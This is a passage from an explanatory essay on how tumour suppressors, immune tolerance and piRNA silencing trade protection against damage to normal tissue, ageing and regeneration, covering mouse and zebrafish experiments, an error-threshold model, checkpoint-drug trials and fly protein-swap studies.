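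The result also fits Williams's argument only in part. The early benefit in his argument comes from having p53 at all, since mice without it develop cancer young. In the 2002 mice, extra p53 activity mostly prevented tumours that appear late in life, and its harm also came late. The result shows that too much suppression can shorten life even while it prevents cancer, but not that the normal amount of p53 causes normal ageing.

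### Removing a suppressor from ageing mice

Researchers have tested that claim more directly by removing suppressors. Some experiments used mice without telomerase, the enzyme that rebuilds the protective caps (telomeres) on the ends of chromosomes. After several generations, these mice have very short telomeres and badly damaged chromosomes, and they cannot properly renew their blood or gut lining. When researchers also deleted p21, the gene through which p53 halts cell division, both tissues largely recovered. The telomeres were still short and the DNA still damaged, so the loss of renewal must have come largely from the cells' response to damage.

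In 2006, three teams reported similar experiments on old mice that lacked p16INK4a, a protein whose levels rise with age in many tissues as stem cells and other dividing cells become less active. The teams examined cells that form new neurons in the forebrain, insulin-producing cells in the pancreas, and blood-forming stem cells. According to Ruzankina and Brown, deleting p16INK4a restored much of the ability to multiply that all three cell types had lost with age, and the tissues regenerated better. Deletion did not have this effect in every type of stem cell that researchers tested.

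Mice without p16INK4a had better stem cells but did not live longer. Sato, Kawamata and colleagues (2015) note in *Ablation of the p16INK4a tumour suppressor reverses ageing phenotypes of klotho mice* that such mice die of cancer long before most normal mice start to die, so studying them cannot settle whether p16INK4a shortens a normal life. Sato and colleagues therefore removed p16INK4a from a strain that ages very fast because it makes too little of a protein called klotho. These mice lived longer and had healthier bones, lungs and skin.

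Losing p16INK4a helped these mice because their kidneys then made more klotho, and the result does not prove that senescent cells had been ageing them. Removing p16INK4a did not help mice with no klotho gene at all. So p16INK4a can also promote ageing by turning down a useful gene in the kidney, whatever it does to stem cells.

The opposite experiment, adding p16INK4a, has given mixed results. Ruzankina and Brown report that raising it to old-age levels reduced regeneration in the pancreas, whereas Carrasco-Garcia and colleagues describe the effects of constant overproduction in the pancreas and brain as minimal. Carrasco-Garcia and colleagues also cite work on mice in which researchers could turn p16INK4a production up and down. Turning it up made young mice lose weight and hair and develop curved spines. These changes were reversible, and the researchers found no increase in the usual chemical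 sign of senescence in the gut, so some of the harm may come from cells that have only temporarily stopped dividing.

### Muscle cells and zebrafish fins

Salamanders and many fish can regrow a lost limb or fin. After an amputation, some specialised cells near the wound become less specialised and start dividing again. They help form a blastema, a mass of rapidly dividing cells that produces the missing part. Mammals form a blastema after very few injuries, and a mature mammalian muscle cell normally never divides again.

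Two of the brakes described above, Rb and ARF, help keep it that way. *Restoring the Cell Cycle and Proliferation Competence in Terminally Differentiated Skeletal Muscle* reviews experiments in which researchers removed Rb from the mature muscle cells of mice. The machinery for division started up, but the cells did not copy their DNA. A team at Stanford University then suppressed Arf, the mouse version of ARF, in cultured muscle cells whose Rb brake was also impaired. These cells lost their specialised form and multiplied.

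*Turning terminally differentiated skeletal muscle cells into regenerative progenitors* supports the idea that Arf helps stop mature muscle cells from dividing again. The experiments, all in laboratory dishes, used a chemical treatment that breaks muscle fibres up into single cells. Cells from a laboratory line that usually lacks Arf started dividing again. Muscle cells taken fresh from mice, which had Arf, also broke up, but the researchers found no DNA copying in the 435 they examined. Loss of Rb and ARF are common steps towards cancer, so deleting both in a living animal would be a dangerous way to repair its muscles.

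A team at the University of California, San Francisco, including Jason Pomerantz, who had also worked on the Stanford study, later tried the reverse experiment in living fish. Zebrafish regrow their fins and have no ARF gene. The team also found no ARF gene in the salamander and frog genomes it searched, although chickens, mice and humans all have one. In *The human ARF tumor suppressor senses blastema activity and suppresses epimorphic tissue* (Hesse, Kouklis and colleagues, 2015), the team first gave zebrafish the human DNA that switches ARF on, attached to a gene for a fluorescent protein, so that the fish glowed wherever human ARF would have been active.

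The embryos were full of dividing cells but did not glow, except for a marker the team had added to the heart. Uninjured fins and fins with a simple cut did not glow either. When the team amputated part of a fin, the stump began to glow within 12 hours. The glow peaked at two days and disappeared within six. Far more of the Rb carried phosphate in a regrowing fin than in an embryo, so more E2F was free to switch ARF on.

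The researchers then gave fish the human ARF gene, controlled by the same human switch. The fish developed normally and grew to normal size. But six days after amputation, the new fins of one line were 55 per cent shorter than those of ordinary fish, and those of another line were 44 per cent shorter. The fins were still incomplete after a month. A drug that blocks p53 restored regrowth.

In a third set of fish, a burst of heat switched ARF on. Their new fins were about 30 per cent shorter, with fewer cells dividing and more dying. The fins reached full length once the heat treatment stopped. ARF made no difference in fish with a disabled p53 gene. *Human ARF Specifically Inhibits Epimorphic Regeneration in the Zebrafish Heart* extends the finding to the heart, which zebrafish can also regrow after injury.

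These experiments show that ARF can block regrowth in an animal otherwise capable of it, but not that ARF is the reason mammals cannot regrow limbs. Mammals differ from fish in many genes, and Hesse and colleagues think changing just one is unlikely to be enough. The pattern across species is also weak evidence, since it rests on a handful of genomes, and birds and mammals share much else that fish and amphibians lack. Still, the fish experiments show that a tumour suppressor can respond to a regrowing fin as it would to a tumour, without interfering with growth or simple healing.

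### Extra suppressors under normal control

Several kinds of mice with stronger tumour suppression do not age early, which suggests that suppression does not always reduce tissue repair. García-Cao, García-Cao and colleagues (2002), in *‘Super p53’ mice exhibit enhanced DNA damage response, are tumor resistant*, added complete copies of the p53 gene and the surrounding DNA that controls it. The mice responded more strongly to DNA damage, resisted tumours and aged normally. *Increased gene dosage of Ink4a/Arf results in cancer resistance and normal aging* reports the same for mice with an extra copy of the region that contains both p16INK4a and ARF. Mice with less Mdm2, and so more p53, also resisted cancer without ageing early.

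Mice that had both the extra p53 gene and the extra p16INK4a and ARF region did better still, living significantly longer than normal mice. Carrasco-Garcia and colleagues note that this remained true when the researchers left out every animal with cancer, so the extra genes must also have delayed other causes of death. One possible reason is that p53 removes damaged cells before they can accumulate. Consistent with this, deleting p53 worsened degeneration in several strains of mice with faulty telomeres or faulty DNA repair.

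Elephants are another apparent exception. They don't get far more cancer than humans, even though they have many times as many cells and can live for more than 60 years. Bertolaso and Dieli mention that large, long-lived species seem to have additional ways of suppressing tumours. In elephants these may include extra copies of TP53, the gene for p53. Elephants have about 20 copies and humans have one, but most of the extra copies are incomplete, and biologists still disagree about how many of them do anything. Elephant cells do kill themselves more readily than human cells when radiation damages their DNA. This suggests that strong suppression is compatible with a long life, but elephants differ from humans in too many other ways for the comparison to show that the extra copies have no drawbacks.

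The mice with extra p53 genes and the mice that aged early differ in how their p53 is controlled. The p53 fragment in the early-ageing mice from 2002 lacks the part that Mdm2 attaches to. Carrasco-Garcia and colleagues conclude that the fragment escapes destruction and keeps p53 active all the time. An extra copy of the complete gene is controlled normally, so it strengthens the response when a cell is damaged and does little otherwise.

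That explanation is plausible, but the 2002 data don't establish it. Tyner and colleagues found little p53 in the mutants' kidneys before irradiation, just as in normal mice, and they could not detect the fragment in the animals' tissues. The strength of suppression may also have differed between the two kinds of mice, because the complete extra genes raised p53 activity only modestly.

The zebrafish are better evidence that the harm a suppressor does depends on when it is active. Many embryos died when heat forced them to make ARF, but embryos with the same gene under its human switch never turned it on and developed normally.

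But the fish also show that normal control does not prevent every harm. Their ARF came on only when its own switch responded, yet it still stopped their fins from regrowing. The switch responded to cell divisions in a blastema but not to those in an embryo, which produced weaker signals. Mice have little ability to regrow tissue in this way, which may be one reason why an extra copy of ARF did not seem to harm them. A mouse's long life in a laboratory cage shows that its ordinary tissue renewal is working, but is little evidence of how extra ARF would affect abilities that the species no longer has.

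The evidence so far does not suggest that p53 speeds up ageing in people, according to a review by Carrasco-Garcia and colleagues. They cite a common variant of p53 that is better at stopping cells from dividing than at killing them, and whose carriers live longer.

### Senescent cells in healing wounds

Some arrested cells seem to help with repair. When researchers killed the senescent cells in the skin wounds of mice, the wounds closed more slowly, because the cells had been releasing a protein that speeds healing. Injured muscle also produces senescent cells. *Cellular senescence in skeletal muscle regeneration*, a recent review, describes a 2015 experiment in which Le Roux and colleagues injected a toxin into the leg muscles of young mice. Healthy muscle contained no senescent cells, but they appeared early in the repair and later disappeared. Over half carried a marker of blood vessel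 lining. None carried the marker of muscle stem cells, so the cells that rebuild muscle had apparently not been arrested.

Mice with a defective p16INK4a and ARF region had about 25 per cent fewer senescent cells after the injury, while mice without p53 had the usual number. The genes that prevent old stem cells from dividing may therefore also help young muscle heal. Whether senescence helps or harms a tissue probably depends on which cells become senescent and how long they remain in it.

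## Autoimmunity and where an immune system draws the line

Unlike the tumour suppressors p53 and ARF, which act inside the cell they stop, immune cells inspect other cells and kill some of them. Most of their targets are viruses, bacteria and other invaders that were never part of the body, which limits the comparison with a group that polices its own members. Invaders also spread to other hosts, where their descendants can keep evolving better ways to avoid detection, whereas a tumour normally dies with the patient. But immune cells also attack tumours, which are part of the body, and sometimes healthy tissue. To limit the damage to healthy tissue, the body has to suppress many of its own immune cells.

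### T cells with random receptors

T cells are white blood cells. Helper T cells alert other immune cells to an infection, and killer T cells destroy infected cells and some tumour cells. Each T cell carries its own version of a surface protein called a receptor. Other cells display fragments of the proteins they contain, and a T cell may respond when its receptor fits one of those fragments.

The human genome is far too small to hold a separate gene for every T cell receptor, so each developing T cell joins randomly chosen gene segments. According to the Nobel Prize's scientific background paper *Immune tolerance* (2025), one of the two chains in a typical receptor draws on 54 segments of one type and 61 of another. The second chain draws on about 67, 2 and 14 segments of three types. Joining these segments could produce about six million pairs of chains. The cell also adds and removes DNA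 bases at random where the segments meet, which raises the theoretical number of receptors above 10^15.

The body generates T cell receptors at random, so some T cells can detect a virus that no human has met before. Others have receptors that fit the body's own proteins, and these self-reactive cells could attack healthy tissue. The body cannot produce only the useful receptors, because the invaders it will meet are unpredictable.

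### Deletion in the thymus

T cells mature in the thymus, an organ behind the breastbone. Certain cells there use a gene called *AIRE* to make proteins that otherwise occur only in particular organs, and display fragments of them to the young T cells. A T cell that binds strongly to a fragment kills itself. People with a faulty *AIRE* gene develop autoimmune disease in several glands.

McDonald, Bunker and colleagues (2015), in *Crossreactive αβ T cell receptors are the predominant targets of thymocyte negative selection*, put individual random receptors into developing T cells. About 85 per cent of the receptors produced no signal, and T cells without a signal normally die of neglect. Another 7.5 per cent produced a moderate signal, which lets a cell survive. The remaining 7.5 per cent produced a strong signal, which leads to deletion. The thymus therefore rejected about half of the receptors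 that could bind to anything it displayed.

Yet many self-reactive cells escape. *Clonal Deletion Prunes but Does Not Eliminate Self-Specific alpha beta CD8+ T Lymphocytes* (2015) reports a test of this in human blood. One of the proteins tested comes from a gene on the Y chromosome, so men's bodies make it and women's do not. If deletion were complete, men would have no killer T cells that recognize this protein, but they had about a third as many as women. The men's cells did not respond to ordinary stimulation, although a stronger stimulus could activate them.

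Iranzo and Villoslada (2014), in *Autoimmunity and tumor immunology*, offer a simple explanation for the escapes. A maturing T cell sees only a sample of the body's proteins. Suppose it encounters *t* displayed fragments, and a particular protein supplies a share *a* of all the fragments on display. The chance that the T cell never meets that protein is

*e*^(−*at*).

If *t* is 1,000, a protein that supplies one fragment in a hundred will almost never go undetected. But a protein that supplies one in 10,000 will go undetected about 90 per cent of the time, and T cells that could attack it will leave the thymus.

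The common proteins in this model are fairly safe from attack because the T cells that fit them have died, and the rarest are fairly safe because cells seldom display them. The proteins most at risk lie in between, where *a* is about 1/*t*. Many of these have a second safeguard, because a T cell responds only after finding several copies of the same fragment on one cell, and a scarce protein rarely supplies enough.

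That safeguard can fail if an infection makes the protein more abundant. Iranzo and Villoslada calculate that, in one such case, the immune system could be up to a third as likely to attack the protein by mistake as to attack the invader. Tumours also make some scarce proteins in large amounts, so the same leftover T cells can help detect cancer. If the thymus removed every self-reactive cell, the body would lose some of that protection.

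Deleting all of these T cells might also leave the body open to infection. A receptor that fits one of the body's proteins may also fit a fragment of a virus, and the researchers who did the blood study suggest that complete deletion would leave gaps that pathogens could exploit. To support this, they tried all 20 possible building blocks at one position in a fragment of the hepatitis C virus. Among a random group of blood donors, they found T cells that fit every version.

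Suppression plausibly reduces adaptability here, but the evidence is indirect. The blood donors' T cells show that ordinary deletion left no gap in recognition of that part of the virus, but nobody compared these donors with people whose thymus deletes more T cells. *Diversity, Equality, and Inclusion in the naïve T Cell Receptor Repertoire*, a review, notes that it is still hard to link cell death in the thymus to particular gaps.

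### Restraining the cells that escape

Regulatory T cells hold back other T cells outside the thymus. In 1995 the immunologist Shimon Sakaguchi and his colleagues took T cells from healthy mice, removed those with a surface protein called CD25, and injected the rest into mice that had no thymus. The recipients developed autoimmune disease in the thyroid, stomach, pancreas, adrenal glands and joints. If the team injected the CD25 cells soon afterward, the mice stayed healthy.

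Many immunologists remained sceptical about regulatory T cells, partly because an earlier theory of "suppressor" T cells had collapsed when the gene region it relied on turned out not to exist. Better evidence came from scurfy mice, a strain whose males die within weeks as T cells destroy their organs. Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell found that these mice have a broken gene, which they named *Foxp3*, and that adding a working copy prevented the disease. Boys with a faulty version of the human gene develop a similar disease, IPEX, which is fatal without a stem cell transplant. Later experiments showed that regulatory T cells cannot develop properly without *Foxp3*.

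Some regulatory T cells release substances that calm other immune cells, and some take up a growth factor that other T cells need. They also quieten the immune response after an infection. A drawback, according to the Nobel Prize's *They understood how the immune system is kept in check* (2025), is that tumours can attract large numbers of these cells and so gain protection from attack.

Restraining T cells that react to the body's own proteins preserves variation that deleting them would destroy, but restraint may be less reliable. *CD4+ T cell tolerance to tissue-restricted self antigens* (2015) compared helper T cells that recognize proteins found in different tissues. Regulatory T cells controlled the response to lung and intestinal proteins, but repeated exposure to the protein broke down that control. Tolerance based on deletion survived the same treatment. A body that keeps more of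 its variation may therefore face a higher risk of autoimmune disease.

### A model of the threshold

Immune detectors make mistakes because dangerous and harmless things can look alike. Metcalf and Koskella (2019), in *Protective microbiomes can limit the evolution of host pathogen defense*, give the example of flagellin, a protein in the tails that many bacteria swim with. Plants and animals use it to detect infection, but harmless and even helpful bacteria also have it. So a host has to settle how strong a signal must be to trigger a response.

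Metcalf and Graham (2018), in *Schedule and magnitude of reproductive investment under immune trade-offs explains sex differences in immunity*, describe the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity with one equation:

sensitivity = 1 − *e*^(−*γ*(1 − specificity)).

Here 1 − specificity is the false-attack rate, the share of harmless cases that the system attacks. *γ* measures how well the system can tell threats from the body's own molecules. When *γ* is 10, a system that attacks 10 per cent of harmless cases catches 63 per cent of threats. Lowering its threshold until it attacks 25 per cent of harmless cases raises the share of threats it catches to 92 per cent. When *γ* is 30, the system catches 95 per cent of threats while attacking only 10 per cent of harmless cases.

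The best threshold depends on what the errors cost. The following version uses invented costs and is only an illustration. Let *M* be the cost of missing a threat, *F* the cost of a false attack, and *π* the share of encounters that involve a real threat. If *f* is the false-attack rate, the average cost of an encounter is

*πMe*^(−*γf*) + (1 − *π*)*Ff*.

The first part falls as *f* rises, because the system misses fewer threats, and the second part grows. Their sum is smallest when

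*f* = (1/*γ*) ln[*γπM* / ((1 − *π*)*F*)].

If the expression in square brackets is less than 1, the best policy is never to attack. Suppose a missed threat does 100 units of harm and a false attack does 5.

| Discrimination (*γ*) | Share of encounters that are threats (*π*) | Best false-attack rate | Sensitivity | Share of attacks that hit harmless targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 24% | 90% | 83% |
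| 30 | 5% | 12% | 97% | 69% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 30 | 0.5% | 4% | 67% | 92% |

In the first row, five out of six attacks are mistakes even though the threshold is the best one. Harmless encounters are 19 times as common as threats, and a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false attack, so attacking on weak evidence does less harm overall. A high proportion of false attacks is therefore not enough to show that a suppressor is too aggressive. An observer would also need to know how common threats are and how much harm a miss would do.

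The third row differs from the first only in its base rate, the share of encounters that involve a threat. With threats ten times rarer, almost no response is worthwhile. A threshold that was right when threats were common can do more harm than good after they become rare.

Unlike a change of threshold, better discrimination can reduce both kinds of error. In the first two rows, raising *γ* from 10 to 30 halves the false-attack rate, increases sensitivity and cuts the average cost from 1.6 to 0.7. But when threats are rare, as in the last two rows, false attacks rise from almost none to 4 per cent at the best threshold for the better detector, because it becomes worthwhile to respond to cases that were best ignored with the poorer one. The same trade-off affects genomes that silence mobile DNA and AI models that refuse dangerous requests.

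Metcalf and Graham measure harm by the risk of death instead of using invented numbers. In their version, *M* is the risk of dying from an undetected infection minus the risk of dying from the damage done by fighting a detected one. The formula for the best threshold is otherwise the same. They also let the strength of the response vary and found two good strategies. An animal can detect infections readily and respond mildly, so that its frequent false attacks do less damage, or it can miss more infections and respond forcefully to those it detects.

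They think this may help explain differences between the sexes. Female mammals often detect pathogens better than males, while males tend to attack infected cells more forcefully. In the model, the sex that invests more in its young evolves higher sensitivity if that investment exposes it to more infection or makes infection more dangerous. It therefore predicts the reverse pattern in seahorses, whose males carry the young. Comparing seahorses with mammals could test the idea, though the species also differ in other ways.

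The best threshold also depends on age. *Optimal immune specificity at the intersection of host life history and parasite epidemiology* (Downie, Mayer and colleagues, 2021) extended the model to animals whose risk of infection changes when they mature. In species that start breeding later, selection could favour fewer or more false attacks, depending on whether the risk fell or rose at that age. Finding the best threshold therefore requires information about the animal's life and surroundings as well as a good model of the detector.

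When two groups are impossible to tell apart, an intermediate threshold has no advantage. Metcalf and Koskella found that a host whose useful bacteria look exactly like pathogens does best by attacking either everything or nothing. Attacking nothing is more likely to be the better option if immune responses greatly reduce the host's fitness or if the useful bacteria protect it from pathogens. But a host lineage that has lost its defences this way may then be vulnerable to a new pathogen.

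### Self-reactive antibodies in Soay sheep

If sensitivity and specificity trade off in real animals, those that respond more strongly to invaders should also respond more strongly to their own tissues. Downie and colleagues cite evidence that the two responses rise together. Researchers have been able to study how this affects survival and reproduction in a wild flock of Soay sheep on the Scottish island of Hirta.

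Graham, Hayward and colleagues (2010), in *Fitness correlates of heritable variation in antibody responsiveness in a wild mammal*, measured antibodies that bind to the contents of the cell nucleus, using sheep blood sampled every August for 11 years. Antibodies are proteins that attach to a target and help the immune system attack it. Self-reactive antibodies like these are common in some human autoimmune diseases. Sheep that had them tended to have stronger antibody responses in general, and part of the difference between sheep was inherited.

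Adults of both sexes with these antibodies reproduced less, but females with them were more likely to survive harsh winters. Schipani's news report *Strong immunity=low fertility* adds that nearly half the flock may die in such a winter, and that survivors with high antibody levels were less likely to have lambs the following spring. The lambs they did have were more likely to survive their own first winter. In milder years, females with the antibodies had no survival advantage.

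A changing environment could therefore keep both strong and weak responders in the flock, since neither does better in every year. Suppression that made all the sheep equally tolerant of their own molecules might help them through a run of mild winters but cause more of them to die in a severe one. These differences are between whole animals, so natural selection between sheep can act on them, but they don't measure how much the cells inside each sheep vary.

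The study is also limited to correlations, because nobody changed the sheep's antibody levels to see what would happen. *Multivariate immune defences and fitness in the wild*, a follow-up on the same flock, suggests that some self-reactive antibodies may help the body clear away damaged cells. If so, the surviving females may have benefited from the self-reactivity itself, and the antibodies would be a poor measure of mistaken attacks.

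### How common autoimmune disease is

Autoimmune disease is common in people. In a 2023 *Lancet* study of the health records of 22 million people in the United Kingdom, Conrad and colleagues found that 19 autoimmune diseases together affected about one person in ten (13 per cent of women and 7 per cent of men). In 2025, Abend and colleagues reported a lower figure for the United States, 4.6 per cent, using electronic health records and a longer list of diseases. The two teams counted different diseases and used different kinds of records, so the gap probably reflects their methods more than a difference between the populations.

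The higher rate of autoimmune disease in women is consistent with Metcalf and Graham's account of higher female sensitivity, though hormones and the second X chromosome may also contribute. We can't conclude from the overall rate that human immune systems are too aggressive, because the same readiness to attack also prevents infections and tumours, and health records don't include the diseases it prevented.

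The balance may have changed. Graham told Schipani that diseases such as lupus and type 1 diabetes had turned up only in humans and in laboratory, domestic and captive mammals, although wild rodents can have high antibody levels. Vaccines, clean water and antibiotics have made many infections rarer than for most of human history. In the model above, the threshold should be higher when threats are rarer, but an inherited threshold would take many generations to adjust. This lag could explain some of today's autoimmune disease. However, the lack of recorded cases in wild animals might also be because those with a serious autoimmune disease die before anyone diagnoses them.

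### Cancer drugs that release the brakes

Checkpoint drugs provide an experimental test of weakening immune suppression in people, and doctors can count both the benefits and the injuries. T cells carry surface proteins that act as brakes. One, CTLA-4, limits T cell activation by binding to the same molecules as a protein that stimulates T cells. Regulatory T cells also carry CTLA-4. Another brake, PD-1, acts mostly later, on T cells that have already reached the tissues. Many tumours display the molecule that triggers PD-1 and so inhibit the T cells around them.

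In 2010, Hodi and colleagues reported a trial of ipilimumab, a drug that blocks CTLA-4, in 676 people with advanced melanoma, a skin cancer. Patients who received the drug lived for a median of about 10 months, compared with about 6 months for those who received only an experimental vaccine. Severe immune side effects occurred in 10 to 15 per cent of patients on ipilimumab and 3 per cent of those on the vaccine alone. Since both groups had advanced melanoma, the cancer is unlikely to explain most of the reactions in patients on ipilimumab.

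A later trial, CheckMate 067, compared ipilimumab alone, nivolumab (which blocks PD-1) alone, and the two drugs together. It enrolled 945 people with previously untreated advanced melanoma. Larkin and colleagues published the first results in 2015.

| Treatment | Patients whose tumours shrank substantially | Patients with severe side effects from treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Ipilimumab | 19% | 27% |
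| Nivolumab | 44% | 16% |
| Both drugs | 58% | 55% |

The side effects included inflammation of the bowel and liver, as one would expect if T cells were attacking healthy tissue. Some of the severe side effects may not have been autoimmune, and doctors could control many of them by suppressing the immune system again. Ten years after the trial began, about 43 per cent of patients given both drugs were alive, compared with 37 per cent of those given nivolumab alone and 19 per cent of those given ipilimumab alone.

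Adding ipilimumab to nivolumab seems to lower the threshold for immune attack, since it increased both the attacks on tumours and the damage to healthy tissue. But a change in threshold does not explain why nivolumab alone shrank more tumours than ipilimumab alone and also caused fewer severe side effects. The kind of restraint removed mattered as well as the amount. A likely reason is that nivolumab blocks PD-1, which has much of its effect at the tumour, while ipilimumab blocks CTLA-4, which restrains T cells throughout the body.

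These patients were known to have a cancer that would probably kill them, so failing to attack it was extremely dangerous. In a healthy person, the same drugs would have few tumours to act on but would put just as much healthy tissue at risk. The trials show that the normal brakes protect some tumours, but they give no reason to think that people would be healthier without the brakes.

### Mutation and selection among B cells

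B cells, the white blood cells that produce antibodies, mutate quickly and compete, and the winners multiply, a process that the body otherwise works hard to prevent. Before this happens, the body removes many dangerous B cells, as it does with T cells. *Antibody Dynamics Simulation*, a modelling paper, describes how young B cells in the bone marrow die if their receptors bind too strongly to the body's own molecules.

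When one of the remaining B cells meets an invader that its receptor fits, it may enter a germinal centre, a temporary cluster of cells in a lymph node or the spleen. There it divides rapidly. An enzyme called AID mutates the cell's antibody genes at roughly a million times the normal rate, so its descendants make slightly different antibodies. Many are worse than the original, and a few are better.

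The B cells then compete for pieces of the invader that other cells in the germinal centre hold on their surfaces. A B cell with a better receptor captures more pieces and displays more of them to helper T cells, which signal it to survive and divide. B cells that receive too little help die. The survivors can mutate and compete again, and after several weeks the antibodies may bind the invader a hundred times more tightly than at the start.

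B cells in a germinal centre differ and compete much as cells in a growing tumour do, but a B cell normally reproduces more only if it makes an antibody that binds the invader better. The body lets these cells differ and compete, but ties their reproduction to something it needs.

An experiment on mice shows that the mutations themselves are useful. In 2011 Wei and colleagues bred mice with an altered form of AID that could barely mutate antibody genes but still did the enzyme's other main job, switching antibodies from one class to another. The mice had normal amounts of antibodies, but bacteria multiplied excessively in their small intestines, and the animals had weaker defences against a gut pathogen and cholera toxin. The researchers had suppressed variation while leaving most of the rest of the immune system working, so they could measure what the animals lost.

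Several limits keep the process from spreading. AID acts mainly on antibody genes and is highly active only in certain B cells at certain stages. Helper T cells, already selected in the thymus, control which B cells survive, and a mutated B cell that now binds the body's own molecules often fails to get their help. Regulatory T cells restrain the reaction as a whole. Most germinal centres shut down within weeks of an infection.

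These limits sometimes fail. AID occasionally mutates or breaks other genes, including some that control cell division, and most human B-cell lymphomas develop from cells that have been through a germinal centre. Some mutated B cells also make antibodies against the body and contribute to diseases such as lupus.

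## Silencing of mobile DNA and its damage to ordinary genes

An animal's young do not inherit the rapid mutations in antibody genes, because these occur in B cells, but they can inherit the mutations that transposable elements cause in eggs and sperm. Transposable elements are stretches of DNA that can copy themselves to other places in the genome. Mérel, Boulesteix and colleagues (2020), in *Transposable elements in Drosophila*, counted about 35,000 insertions in the reference genome of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, where transposable elements make up about a fifth of the DNA. In maize they make up as much as 80 per cent of the DNA.

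About two thirds of the fly's insertions are retrotransposons. The cell transcribes a retrotransposon into RNA, and an enzyme that the retrotransposon codes for turns the RNA back into DNA. The new copy joins the genome somewhere else, and the original stays where it was. The rest of the insertions are DNA transposons. Many of these move without being copied, because their enzyme cuts them out of one place and inserts them in another. Their numbers can still grow if they move while the cell is duplicating its chromosomes. An element may then go from a part that the cell has already duplicated to one that it hasn't, and be duplicated again.

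### How an element can spread while doing harm

If an animal carries an ordinary gene on only one chromosome of a pair, half of its offspring inherit it. If a transposable element on that chromosome copies itself to a chromosome in another pair, three quarters of the offspring inherit at least one copy. Transposable elements can therefore multiply without helping the animal, so they compete with its other genes.

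Suppose each copy produces *u* new copies per generation and reduces the animal's fitness by a fraction *s*. While both numbers are small, the average number of copies per animal grows each generation by a factor of about

1 + *u* − *s*.

The element spreads whenever *u* is greater than *s*. If *u* is 1 per cent and *s* is 0.5 per cent, the number of copies doubles in about 140 generations, even though every new copy slightly harms the animals.

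This depends on sex, because mating brings the element into family lines that lacked it. In a purely clonal lineage, an element could not leave the family it was damaging, much as *Buchnera* cannot leave its aphid.

### How piRNAs silence elements

Animals use short RNA molecules called piRNAs to silence transposable elements in the germline, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm. In flies, piRNAs are 23 to 30 bases long. Many piRNAs come from clusters, which are regions of the genome full of old, inactive elements. A new element that lands in a cluster becomes a source of piRNAs that match its sequence.

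In flies, the protein Aubergine carries piRNAs outside the nucleus. When a piRNA pairs with a mobile element's RNA, Aubergine cuts that RNA. The cell makes some of the pieces into more piRNAs, so an active element increases the supply of piRNAs against itself. Inside the nucleus, a related protein, Piwi, uses piRNAs to recognize an element's RNA while the cell is still transcribing it. Piwi then brings in an enzyme that chemically marks the DNA's packaging there, which can shut down transcription.

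In experiments on worms, piRNAs needed a close match to their target in one part of their sequence but tolerated a few mismatches elsewhere, according to the trade journal Drug Target Review. Tolerating mismatches helps piRNAs recognize a mobile element that has mutated, but it also makes them more likely to match an ordinary gene. UChicago Medicine's *Small molecules set up security system to defend the genome* adds that the worm's own genes have features that exempt them from the piRNAs' search.

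Crosses between fly strains show how much the silencing matters. Daughters are sterile when their father carries certain mobile elements and their mother lacks them, but fertile when the mother carries the elements and the father lacks them. The daughters inherit the elements either way, but only mothers that carry them put matching piRNAs into their eggs.

### Why do the silencing proteins evolve so fast?

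The piRNA proteins evolve unusually fast, even though the system can make new piRNAs for each new element and so would not seem to need new proteins. *The evolution of RNAi as a defence against viruses and transposable elements* places the genes for three of them, including Aubergine, among the fastest-evolving 5 per cent in the fly genome. Palmer, Hadfield and Obbard (2018), in *RNA-Interference Pathways Display High Rates of Adaptive Protein Evolution in Multiple Invertebrates*, found a similar pattern across six insects and two worms, strongest in the genes most likely to defend against viruses and transposable elements. Cagliani (2026) reports signs of positive selection on several piRNA proteins in primates.

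The older explanation is an arms race. An element evolves a way to avoid silencing, selection favours proteins that silence it again, and the cycle repeats. In some versions the element produces something that disables the silencing proteins, as many viruses do to their hosts' defences. *The birth of piRNAs*, a review, gives reasons to doubt that transposable elements can do this. An element that disabled the whole system would also release every other element in the genome, and it might sterilize the animal it needs to be passed on. Still, some researchers have proposed that one fly protein, Rhino, changed to escape such an inhibitor.

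Blumenstiel, Erwin and Hemmer (2016), in *What Drives Positive Selection in the Drosophila piRNA Machinery?*, proposed a different explanation, the genomic autoimmunity hypothesis. When new elements invade, selection favours proteins that silence more sequences, even if they sometimes silence ordinary genes too. Once the elements are under control, the damage to ordinary genes matters more, and selection favours proteins that silence less. The proteins keep changing because the number of active elements keeps rising and falling. The best level of silencing depends on how common the threats are, as in the threshold model of the immune system.

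The two explanations predict different results if a fly receives a piRNA protein from another species. If the host is winning an arms race, the fly's own protein should be better at silencing the fly's mobile elements. If selection has also reduced autoimmunity, the foreign protein should do more damage to the fly's ordinary genes, because it has not been selected to avoid them.

### Swapping proteins between two species

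Wang, Barbash and Kelleher (2020), in *Adaptive evolution among cytoplasmic piRNA proteins leads to decreased genomic auto-immunity*, ran this test on Aubergine, Armitage and Spindle-E, three proteins that work outside the nucleus. *D. melanogaster* females that lack any one of them are sterile. The researchers gave such females a working gene for the missing protein from either *D. melanogaster* or its close relative *D. simulans*, always at the same place in the genome, and then measured the RNA from mobile elements and from ordinary genes.

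Both versions restored fertility, though the *D. simulans* versions did so less well. The two silenced mobile elements equally well except in five families, all of which the *D. simulans* protein silenced more strongly.

This is the opposite of what we would expect if the host were winning. Wang and colleagues suggest that the elements had evolved to escape the proteins of the species they live in. One of the five, *tirant*, fits this suggestion because it is unusually active in *D. melanogaster* but is disappearing from *D. simulans*. But with only five families, all five would agree by chance about one time in 16 if each were equally likely to go either way.

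The results for ordinary genes were closer to the autoimmunity prediction. The foreign versions of Aubergine and Armitage reduced the activity of more genes than the native versions did, but the effect on any one gene was tiny. Of the 487 genes that either version of Armitage repressed, only six differed significantly in activity between the two versions. For Aubergine it was five of 132, and those measurements came from a single biological replicate.

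Wang and colleagues think the extra repression occurred because the foreign proteins stick directly to the RNA of ordinary genes more often, which would also explain why these flies made piRNAs slightly less efficiently. The extra repression did not come from extra piRNAs against those genes.

The researchers also raise another possibility. A *D. simulans* protein may fit poorly with its *D. melanogaster* partner proteins, leaving it free to bind to other things. The damage could then be a side effect of the mismatch, and native proteins might do less harm even if selection had never acted against autoimmunity. Kelleher (2021), in *Protein-Protein Interactions Shape Genomic Autoimmunity in the Adaptively Evolving Rhino-Deadlock-Cutoff Complex*, found this effect in proteins that work inside the nucleus. *D. simulans* versions of Cutoff and of parts of Rhino repressed more *D. melanogaster*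 genes only because they were incompatible with their partners.

The swaps show that changes in these proteins can alter how much the proteins damage ordinary genes, but they are weaker evidence that avoiding such damage drove the changes.

### Comparing species with more and fewer elements

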